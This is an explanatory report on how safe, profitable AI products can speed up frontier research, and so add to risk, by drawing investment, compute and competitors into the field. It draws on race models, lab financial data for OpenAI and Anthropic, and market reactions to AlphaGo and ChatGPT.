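# How safe AI products can add to risk by drawing money and talent into frontier research

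## How a harmless product could add to danger

An AI product can harm none of its users and still add to the risk from AI if its success draws money and researchers into building more powerful systems. Suppose a company releases a chatbot that helps people with tax forms and school essays, harms nobody, and earns $20 billion in its first year. Seeing that income, three rivals each double their research budget from $10 billion to $20 billion a year. A few years later, one of them builds a new system sooner than it otherwise could have. If that system turns out to be dangerous, the chatbot is part of the reason it exists already, even though no test of the chatbot would have found anything wrong.

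The argument has four steps. A product succeeds, and its success brings money and people to the lab that released it and to competitors. The labs use both to speed up frontier research, which is work aimed at AI models more capable than any that exist, and faster research raises the chance of a catastrophe. Any of these steps can fail. Competitors might spend the new money on serving customers, or hire researchers who were already doing the same work at another leading lab. The research might run into limits that more money can't overcome, or more capable systems might arrive sooner but be no more dangerous as a result. The usual example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, because competitors' spending rose steeply afterwards.

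### What the money and the people are for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers train one by running huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting billions of internal values to improve its outputs. This takes tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, running for weeks or months. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

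Compute is expensive. According to *The finances of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute and the infrastructure around it cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A data center that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion to build and equip. The extra $30 billion a year in the example would pay for roughly four-fifths of such a data center.

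Most research compute goes to work other than the final training of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which about a tenth went to final training. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took 23 and 12 percent. A doubled budget therefore mainly buys more attempts to find out what works, which researchers have to devise. An older breakdown, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, put research staff at 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, and hardware at 47 to 67 percent.

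A release can also help rivals without bringing them any money. They can study how the product behaves, train their own models on its outputs, or learn that something is possible and concentrate on it. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore need fewer experiments and devote a larger share of their spending to final training. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and with only three companies to compare, Denain and Wu called the evidence inconclusive.

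### Two worries in one sentence

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned about late-stage development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also said that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

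The clause covers the last stretch before AGI and does not mention products. In 2023, OpenAI extended the concern to one of its own releases and called it "acceleration risk". But the clause already includes both ways faster research could raise the danger, by leaving too little time and by creating too much competition. These need separate treatment because the evidence for each is different.

### Less time for safety work

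*What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) argues that the world would be better off if powerful AI took longer to develop, because the work most likely to help was at a very early stage. This work included research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), security against theft, and standards for monitoring dangerous models. Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thought the excitement that follows an impressive demonstration could be more dangerous than any direct harm the system does, and that companies should have a procedure for answering the question "should we put out a product that might lead to more hype?"

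An economist has since put the point into equations. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger at any moment is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use, k is the danger of each step up to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In the calibration a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay has a price as well, since the world spends more months living with each level of model. If safety research taught nobody anything, going slower would make matters worse.

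With these numbers, three racing labs get through the period in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule on how much compute goes into research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 percent. These figures are weak evidence of the real size of the risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative.

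The chatbot example depends heavily on the model's assumption that the speed of capability research depends on how much compute a lab puts into it, while the speed of safety learning depends only on the *share* of compute that goes to safety. If a lab's compute doubles and the shares stay the same, capability research runs about 1.4 times as fast at any given level of capability, safety learning runs no faster, and the 18 months shrink to a little over 14. If money bought safety knowledge as readily as it buys capability, a large increase in investment would do much less harm, and might do none. How far it does is an empirical question, and the model includes an assumption about it but no test of that assumption.

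Karnofsky also gave a reason to doubt that delaying powerful AI makes it safer. If it arrives later, there will be more computing power to run it on, so change may be more abrupt once it does. People in the field call this an overhang, a gap between what existing resources make possible and what anyone has built or noticed, which can close suddenly. Karnofsky still opposed acceleration, partly because powerful AI seemed at least 10 percent likely within ten years, but called this a best guess and said the matter was not clear-cut.

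### More competitors, less caution

The other worry is that a lab in a tight race may not use what it knows about safety, however advanced that research is. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, 2019) describes this as a collective action problem in which competitive pressure could lead companies to invest less in safety than they otherwise would, even though all of them might prefer that everyone took more care.

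The standard model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, the highest score wins, and the winner causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and skill varies over the same range as safety, then the probability of disaster is 1/2 with two teams, 2/3 with three and 4/5 with five. Extra teams also increase the danger when every team knows every other team's skill. But when teams know only their own skill, and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams can lower the danger, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a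 weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

A successful product could add to danger because the money may tempt new companies to enter the field and the product shows rivals how capable its maker is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

Gan reaches a similar result about the number of labs through a different argument. Each of N labs bears only about one Nth of the danger its own speed creates but keeps all the benefit of arriving first, so more labs make each lab race harder. This holds if the industry's total hazard at a given research effort does not grow with the number of labs. If every new lab adds a fixed hazard, each may race less hard, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

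*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave like this by having 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that personal attitudes to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction. In exploratory analysis, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and this held across the statistical models. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Being ahead made players more careful at a statistically significant level in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) but not in the other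 (p = 0.113). The players also put only themselves at risk, whereas an AI lab can put others at risk too.

Competition can also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several that compete to sell products based on it. Competition generally leads the product sellers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The supplier, however, may invest too little, because others receive part of the benefit. Frontier labs are in the supplier's position. The paper also considers harms such as toxic output and misinformation, which customers can notice and respond to by leaving, whereas they cannot easily tell when a lab has skipped precautions on an unreleased system. Karnofsky made much the same distinction when he warned that a model can be safe enough to sell without being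 safe enough for the largest risks.

More competition may also make regulation harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that critics of AI rules, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. One of the 272 experts polled for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) wrote that race dynamics contribute directly to lobbying for deregulation. Karnofsky doubted the more hopeful possibility that a famous chatbot would alert legislators to the risks. He thought the easiest lesson to draw from a powerful AI system was that people like oneself had better be the ones to build it.

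### Structural risk

The chatbot in the example could add to danger through its effect on investors, managers and job offers. Discussions of AI risk usually start instead from harm that a model does, either because somebody misuses it, for instance to write malware, or because it malfunctions, as when a self-driving car fails to recognize a pedestrian. Neither happens with the chatbot, and it doesn't do AI research itself. Models that do are a separate and important way to speed up research. Gan assumes that the same compute yields progress ten times as fast at the end of the modeled period as at the start, because AI models do more of the work. A lab could get that effect from a model it never sold.

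Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called the wider category "structural" risk. They argued that thinking only about misuse and accidents captures just the last step of a causal chain that is often much longer, and they proposed also asking how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railways before 1914. The trains worked as intended, but on one well-known (and disputed) account, their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, which helped bring on the First World War.

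What looks like an ordinary accident can also have a structural cause. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. A catastrophe at the end of the four-link chain would probably also look like a malfunction or misuse at one lab, even though several other labs had helped start the race behind it.

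Labs' own safety frameworks are poorly suited to dealing with this effect. These frameworks are published rules for assessing severe risks from a developer's models and deciding whether to train or release them. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into levels by dangerous capability, set security and deployment measures for each level, and promised to pause training or delay release if it could not meet them. It limited the policy to large-scale harm "directly caused by an AI model". A footnote described broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part as important but outside the document's scope. A chatbot that added to risk only by drawing money and talent into frontier research would therefore pass under this policy.

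Whether the product should pass depends on how large its effect on frontier research is. That depends largely on replaceability, the degree to which the same thing would have happened anyway, through another company or a few months later. If a rival was about to launch the same chatbot, the lab's release brings research spending forward very little. It also depends on whether the lab should count the effect at all, since other people make the decisions that follow. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned that in many structural situations, changing one party's behavior barely changes the risk. In Gan's model, however, when one lab slows down, its rivals partly slow down too, so the industry gets some of the benefit of a rule binding everyone, though much less than all of it.

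## How product income pays for a lab's next models

A lab can fund research with the revenue left over after it pays to serve its customers. Sales also increase the lab's valuation, so it can raise a large sum by selling a small stake, and they reassure suppliers who sign multiyear computing contracts. Among American labs whose main business is selling AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most complete public financial information. Until the end of 2025, neither earned enough from customers to cover its research. In 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose above its total computing costs.

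### Revenue since ChatGPT

OpenAI sold very little before ChatGPT. Fortune reported that the company expected less than $30 million in revenue for 2022. In December 2022, Reuters reported that OpenAI forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024. Its 2024 revenue was about $3.7 billion, according to Epoch AI.

Labs usually report annualized revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A fast-growing company collects much less over the calendar year than its year-end annualized figure. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) noted in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for the year was about $13.1 billion.

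| Annualized revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | about $0.1 billion |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | about $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | $9–10 billion |
| Fall of 2026 | about $50 billion (November) | about $81 billion (October) |

The figures up to 2025 come from statements by the two companies' executives. Those for 2026 come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) and its report on Anthropic's latest filing, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*. The columns are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that before 2026 OpenAI counted only its 20 percent share of what Microsoft earned by selling OpenAI's models.

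Anthropic owes much of its growth to coding agents, AI programs that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision. In October 2025, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, noted that Anthropic had consistently tried to have the best coding model, which had led to strong sales to developers. Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, went on general sale in May 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic put Claude Code's annualized revenue at more than $2.5 billion, over twice the figure at the start of the year. That was less than a fifth of the company's $14 billion total, but many other customers were using Anthropic's models in their own coding tools. Anthropic's total annualized revenue reached $47 billion around the end of May.

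### What investors pay for

Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI on January 23, 2023, less than eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Press reports put the sum at $10 billion and OpenAI's value at about $29 billion. The negotiations began before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in 2019, and The Information reported in October 2022 that the two companies were in advanced talks about a further investment. ChatGPT may still have raised the amount or the price.

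| Date | Lab | Amount raised | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | OpenAI | $10 billion (reported) | $29 billion |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion |
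| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $11 billion (reported) | $1.25 trillion |

Investors have sometimes funded AI companies well before they had much revenue. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, and Anthropic ended that year with only about $100 million in annualized revenue. A few companies have raised billions without any product. As Anthropic grew, its valuation depended less on hopes for distant future revenue, and the ratio of its valuation to its annualized revenue fell from about 37 in September 2025 to about 21 in May 2026.

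OpenAI's fundraising in the fall of 2026 is a rough test of how much investors care about sales. On October 1, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI might raise $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, with annualized revenue near $70 billion. The revenue figure then came down to about $50 billion, partly because of an accounting change, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). In early November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gave a smaller sum and a lower valuation. A $20 billion round at that lower valuation was still open on December 2, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue had not grown for two months, and its quarterly results were running nearly 20 percent below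 its own projections.

We would expect this if revenue supports fundraising, but it isn't proof, because investors could also read Anthropic's accounts for the first time in those weeks and may have preferred a competitor. Even so, the $11 billion was more than OpenAI's revenue for the whole third quarter, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* put at $10 billion.

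### Contracts that assume more sales

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a large share of the money goes to companies that own data centers. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI made deals for at least 10 gigawatts of computing equipment from Nvidia, about 6 from AMD and 10 from Broadcom. Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend the money on Nvidia's chips. At about $38 billion per gigawatt, the three deals would come to nearly $1 trillion. OpenAI's yearly revenue at the time was about $13 billion. For 2026 alone, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute, roughly three times its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

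Anthropic released its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company had committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. A filing two weeks later listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. The two totals probably do not count the same contracts.

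About $452 billion of the larger total is due by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is about $108 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in October. Anthropic can pay only if its sales keep growing or investors make up the difference, and it warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). Product income pays for compute, but a commitment to buy this much compute also gives a lab a strong reason to release its next product soon.

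Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors, much of it that year, and still had $131 billion on hand. Very little of the investors' money has paid for training so far, but it helps suppliers trust that Anthropic can honor contracts for models it has yet to train.

### Serving customers and doing research

Labs use compute to serve customers (inference) and to develop new models. Epoch AI has pieced together how two labs divided their spending, mainly from press reports and documents the labs showed to investors.

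| Compute spending | Research and training | Serving customers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.5 billion |

OpenAI spent about $3 billion more on research compute in 2025 than in 2024, even though research's share of its compute budget fell from nearly three-quarters to about half. Including salaries and other expenses, its research and development cost $19 billion in 2025, well above its revenue. Epoch AI estimated from Anthropic's own projections that the company's total expenses that year were about $9.7 billion, or $5.2 billion more than it earned. Investors covered the shortfall at both labs.

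Within months, Anthropic's sales could now pay for serving customers, training new models and much else. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Whether the company makes a profit depends on the measure. Anthropic told investors that it was profitable on an adjusted basis in the third quarter (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026), but a 24/7 Wall St. headline gave an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, often including share-based pay.

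### One more dollar of sales

Suppose a customer pays Anthropic one more dollar a year for Claude, its AI model. In 2025 Anthropic kept about 40 percent of its revenue after paying for the compute that served its customers. At that rate, about 60 cents of the extra dollar would go to serving the customer, and up to 40 cents could go to research. Those 40 cents also have to cover salaries, marketing and offices, though one more customer adds little to those costs.

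Product income can also help a lab raise money from investors. Between February and May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $33 billion, from $14 billion to $47 billion. Its valuation rose by $520 billion, from $380 billion to $900 billion before counting $65 billion of new investment, or about $16 for each extra dollar of annualized revenue. Anthropic sold about 6.7 percent of the company in that round, so the higher valuation brought in a little over a dollar of additional investment for each extra dollar of annualized revenue.

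On these figures, one dollar of new yearly sales brings in up to 40 cents for research from the customer and makes it possible to raise about a dollar from investors. The customer's money comes in every year they stay, while the investors' money comes only when Anthropic sells shares. The investors' dollar is also much less certain, because that figure attributes the whole rise in valuation to sales. Investors may have paid more because they had seen better models or had become more optimistic about AI in general. If half the rise would have happened anyway, investors would add about 50 cents, and not all of that would go to research.

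Sevilla and colleagues examined OpenAI's finances for the four months in late 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue was about $6 billion and the compute to serve customers cost about $4 billion, which left roughly 30 cents of each dollar of revenue. Microsoft was entitled to about 20 of those cents, so OpenAI kept about 10.

But those averages include the cost of serving free users, which took between 40 and 50 percent of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. Paying users cost about $4.5 billion to serve, or 34 cents per dollar of revenue. A new subscriber who brought no free users along would therefore leave OpenAI about 46 cents per dollar after Microsoft's share. The realistic figure is between 10 and 46 cents, because OpenAI draws its subscribers largely from its free users.

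OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5, and made a gross profit of about $2 billion during the model's four months on sale, so by that measure the model did not pay for itself. Sevilla and colleagues added that an unprofitable model still demonstrates progress, which attracts customers and helps a lab raise money for the next one. A product that loses money can therefore still speed up frontier research, as long as investors believe a later one will make up the loss.

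### When chips are scarcer than money

A lab has a fixed number of chips at any given time, and a chip answering a customer's question can't also run an experiment. This competition was severe in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Parekh, writing in the technology newsletter *AI*, described how shortages were holding back Anthropic's growth. When chips are this scarce, a popular product may take them away from research for months.

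Over a few years, OpenAI's researchers have gained computing capacity even as the company served its products to the public. Epoch AI measures this capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's whole fleet was equivalent to about 384,000 H100s. A year later, research and development alone used the equivalent of about 900,000, more than twice as much, while OpenAI was also serving around a billion people.

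Chip scarcity also weakens the link between product income and frontier research. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. If factories can't make chips any faster, a lab with more income may just outbid another buyer for the same ones. Frontier research as a whole then gains little if the other buyer is also a frontier lab, but more if the chips would have been used for something else, such as recommending videos.

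### The case for selling

In a 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic justified working at the frontier by arguing that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need such a model to study these problems and methods, and training one costs more than donors are likely to give. Customers and investors can supply the money. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it created a for-profit company in 2019, saying that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff.

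Critics reply that the same budget also pays to make the models more capable. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as a plan built around "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and as a claim that the company would lose to its rivals if it didn't get there. He also thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a sales document for investors, so some of this emphasis is to be expected. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But that duty leaves the company free to spend most of its budget on capability.

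Knowing how labs divide their research money between safety and capability would help settle the argument, but the published breakdowns combine both under research and development. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team within a year, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for much smaller amounts.

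The labs' case is strongest for safety questions that can be studied only on a frontier model, but it is a much weaker defense of each further budget increase. If Gan's assumption about safety learning is right, a bigger budget divided in the same way does not speed up that learning. To justify the extra income, a lab would have to raise safety's share or show that its researchers can learn something about safety from the larger model that they could not learn from the previous one.

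## What releases did to spending by rivals, suppliers and governments

A successful release can change how much other organizations spend, as well as what the lab itself earns. In the chatbot example, the three rivals raised their budgets even though they earned nothing from the chatbot. Chipmakers, venture investors and governments can react too. AlphaGo in 2016, ChatGPT in 2022 and DeepSeek R1 in 2025 are good cases for studying this effect because each surprised people who controlled large sums.

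### Why one success moves other people's money

When one investment succeeds, everyone who was wondering whether to invest learns from it. Caplin and Leahy (1998), in *Miracle on Sixth Avenue*, used this idea to explain why lower Sixth Avenue in New York lay dormant for years and then revived quickly. The first shop to open on an empty street risks finding no customers. If it does well, other retailers learn that the street is good without taking that risk. Each retailer therefore has a reason to wait until another has succeeded, and then no reason to delay.

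Suppose an AI project costs $10 billion and will bring in $30 billion if people want the product, and nothing if they don't. A company that puts the chance of demand at one in four expects $7.5 billion in revenue, so it doesn't invest, and neither does any other company with the same estimate. Then a rival's chatbot attracts 100 million users. The companies raise their estimate to three in four, which raises expected revenue to $22.5 billion, and several invest within months, although neither the cost nor the technology has changed. The release has this effect only because it was a surprise, since companies that already believed in the demand would have invested without it.

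An established company may have to respond to a rival's release even if it expects no new revenue. Google took in about $162 billion from search advertising in 2022. If chatbots threatened a tenth of that, Google could spend up to $16 billion a year defending that revenue and still break even. Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, published on Platformonomics, still described the risks to Google's search business as existential.

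Investors also copy each other. In the standard model of herding, which Garcia and Shelegia credit to two papers from 1992, people decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones chose. Suppose each investor has a private hint about AI that is right somewhat more often than it is wrong. If the first two invest, a third with a discouraging hint may reasonably conclude that two good hints outweigh one bad one, and invest too. The third would have invested with either hint, so the fourth learns nothing from that decision and faces the same choice. A hundred funds can invest in a sector based on two hints, and because they have so little information, a modest piece of bad news can make them all leave.

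### AlphaGo and China's national plan

AlphaGo, which was built to play the board game Go and was never sold, was about as harmless as an AI system can be. Its developer was DeepMind, a London lab that Google had bought in 2014. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016, and beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China in May 2017. On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) summarized the plan's goal as making China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

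The direct evidence for a link comes from two professors who had advised China on AI. Quartz reported at the time that they had told The New York Times that the defeats at Go played a role in the plan's ambitions. The Quartz report does not name them or say how large the role was. Allen (2019) wrote in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* that national and local governments did not disclose their total spending on AI, but that it clearly came to tens of billions of dollars.

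Private funding rose as well. *Nation takes big strides in funding AI firms* (Ouyang, 2018) cites figures from CB Insights, which tracks startup funding, showing that AI startups worldwide raised $15.2 billion in 2017, 141 percent more than in 2016. Chinese startups' share of the total rose from 11.3 percent to nearly half, or from about $0.7 billion to more than $7 billion. Funding for startups elsewhere rose by a little under 40 percent.

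Investors outside China had watched the same matches, so something particular to China must explain most of that difference. It could be the prestige of Go there, the plan itself, or a handful of very large deals. SenseTime and Megvii, which sell facial recognition, each raised more than $400 million that year, and their work had little to do with building more general AI. American startups regained the lead in 2018, with $9.7 billion, or 52.3 percent of the world total, according to ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check*.

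AI funding had been rising long before Lee Sedol lost. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* quotes an earlier CB Insights count of deals, which grew from 160 in 2012 to 658 in 2016. In May 2015, the Chinese government had issued Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy that Allen treats as one of the two core documents of its AI policy. The White House published a strategy for AI research in October 2016, which gave Beijing another reason to want its own. New America says China's large technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) places the plan in a tradition of central planning.

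The timing also counts against the idea that the match with Ke Jie prompted the plan. The document covers almost every field, from speech recognition to Arctic robots and military security, and officials are unlikely to have written it in under two months. The 2016 match fits the timing better. The evidence is too weak to call AlphaGo the cause of the plan, but the matches may well have helped the plan's supporters get political attention and a larger budget.

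### ChatGPT, Google and Nvidia

Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The company announced a competing chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, that April. These decisions redirected people and computers that Google already had, but Platformonomics found that the company's data center construction did not clearly speed up for more than a year.

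Spending at the other large technology companies moved in different directions after the same release. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and computing supplier, raised its capital expenditure by 45 percent in 2023, while Amazon's cloud division and Meta cut theirs. Meta was cutting costs after a terrible 2022 and turned toward AI within a smaller budget.

Nvidia's sales show a reaction that is not visible in these totals. The company designs most of the chips on which labs train AI, and it reported data-center revenue of $3.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2023, $10.3 billion two quarters later and $18.4 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2024. The big cloud companies were among its largest customers. If their overall spending barely moved while Nvidia's data-center revenue grew fivefold, they must have been buying AI chips instead of other things, such as ordinary servers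 or warehouses.

Venture investors also moved quickly. AI companies that use Carta, a service that manages startups' share records, raised $754 million in Series A rounds (usually a startup's first large round) in the first quarter of 2023. That was 58 percent more than in the previous quarter, while most other measures of venture funding were falling, according to Carta's *It's been a tough year to raise VC*. The total was still small compared with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI that January. The larger increase came later, with AI companies worldwide raising about $56 billion in 2023 and more than $100 billion in 2024, much of it in a few very large rounds, according to the startup database Crunchbase.

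Low interest rates are a poor explanation for what happened in 2023. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate by 1.5 percentage points between ChatGPT's release and the end of July, which would normally discourage risky investments. Recovery from a bad 2022 explains more, at least for share prices. UCLA Anderson Review reported gains since ChatGPT's release of 150 percent for Nvidia and 142 percent for Meta, but Nvidia's shares had lost about half their value in 2022 and Meta's nearly two-thirds.

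It is harder to rule out that better models drove the spending. ChatGPT was a new product built on existing technology. OpenAI had finished training the model behind it in early 2022, and developers could already pay to use closely related models. The surprise was how many people wanted to talk to ChatGPT. But on March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Nvidia's jump and most of the venture money came after that date, so those figures combine the effect of a popular product with the effect of a better model.

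### Studies with a comparison group

Economists have tried to separate ChatGPT's effect from other influences. An event study measures how prices move in a short window around an announcement. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group strongly affected by an event with the change in a less affected group, so that changes common to both cancel out.

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) had a language model judge whether ChatGPT could help people do each of 19,265 work tasks more effectively. They then scored US listed companies on how exposed their occupations were and sorted them into five groups. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed group gained 0.44 percent a day more than shares in the least exposed, or almost 5 percent altogether. They saw no obvious gap opening between the groups before the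 release. The result also held within industries and when they left out technology companies, so a general technology rally is an unlikely cause.

This is good evidence that investors learned something from a product built on an existing model, but it doesn't show that money went to frontier research. The companies that gained were those whose staff do work that AI might take over, and their owners expected to save on wages.

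Later releases have also moved share prices, though by less. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each company's shares follow weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models. In a five-day window around releases by frontier developers, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7 percent. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the difference was 0.9 percent and statistically weak. Releases by other developers had a smaller effect. Over the whole period, the most exposed companies' shares did better by 0.60 percent a week. The gap was still 0.34 percent a week when Borri and colleagues dropped the weeks with frontier releases, which suggests that investors learn a good deal about AI between launches.

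Evidence from the bond market is a reason not to make too much of such results. Andrews and Farboodi found in 2025 that interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of leading models, most of which their developers kept closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models that anyone can download, bringing the total to 24 closed and 23 open releases. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side, rates fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. One possible explanation for the rise is that open models lead more companies to borrow for systems of their own, but Björkegren also allows that the release dates may have coincided with other news.

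Three difference-in-differences studies examine new companies and their funding:

| Study | Comparison | Main results after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | US venture firms and markets with more or less exposure to generative AI | First investments 12% smaller and 7% more numerous; no significant change in total value; 6% more startups in exposed markets |
| Bena and colleagues | US industries whose tasks people do or do not often bring to Claude | 20% more startup formation in exposed industries |
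| Cai and colleagues | Small areas of the same Chinese city with or without earlier AI patents | About 51,000 extra new companies a quarter, 6% of the national total |

*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that venture firms that had specialized in markets exposed to AI spread their money over more and smaller startups, but did not invest significantly more. This is compatible with the boom in AI funding, because the study compares markets by how much of their work AI can do, and a handful of labs raising billions would barely affect that comparison.

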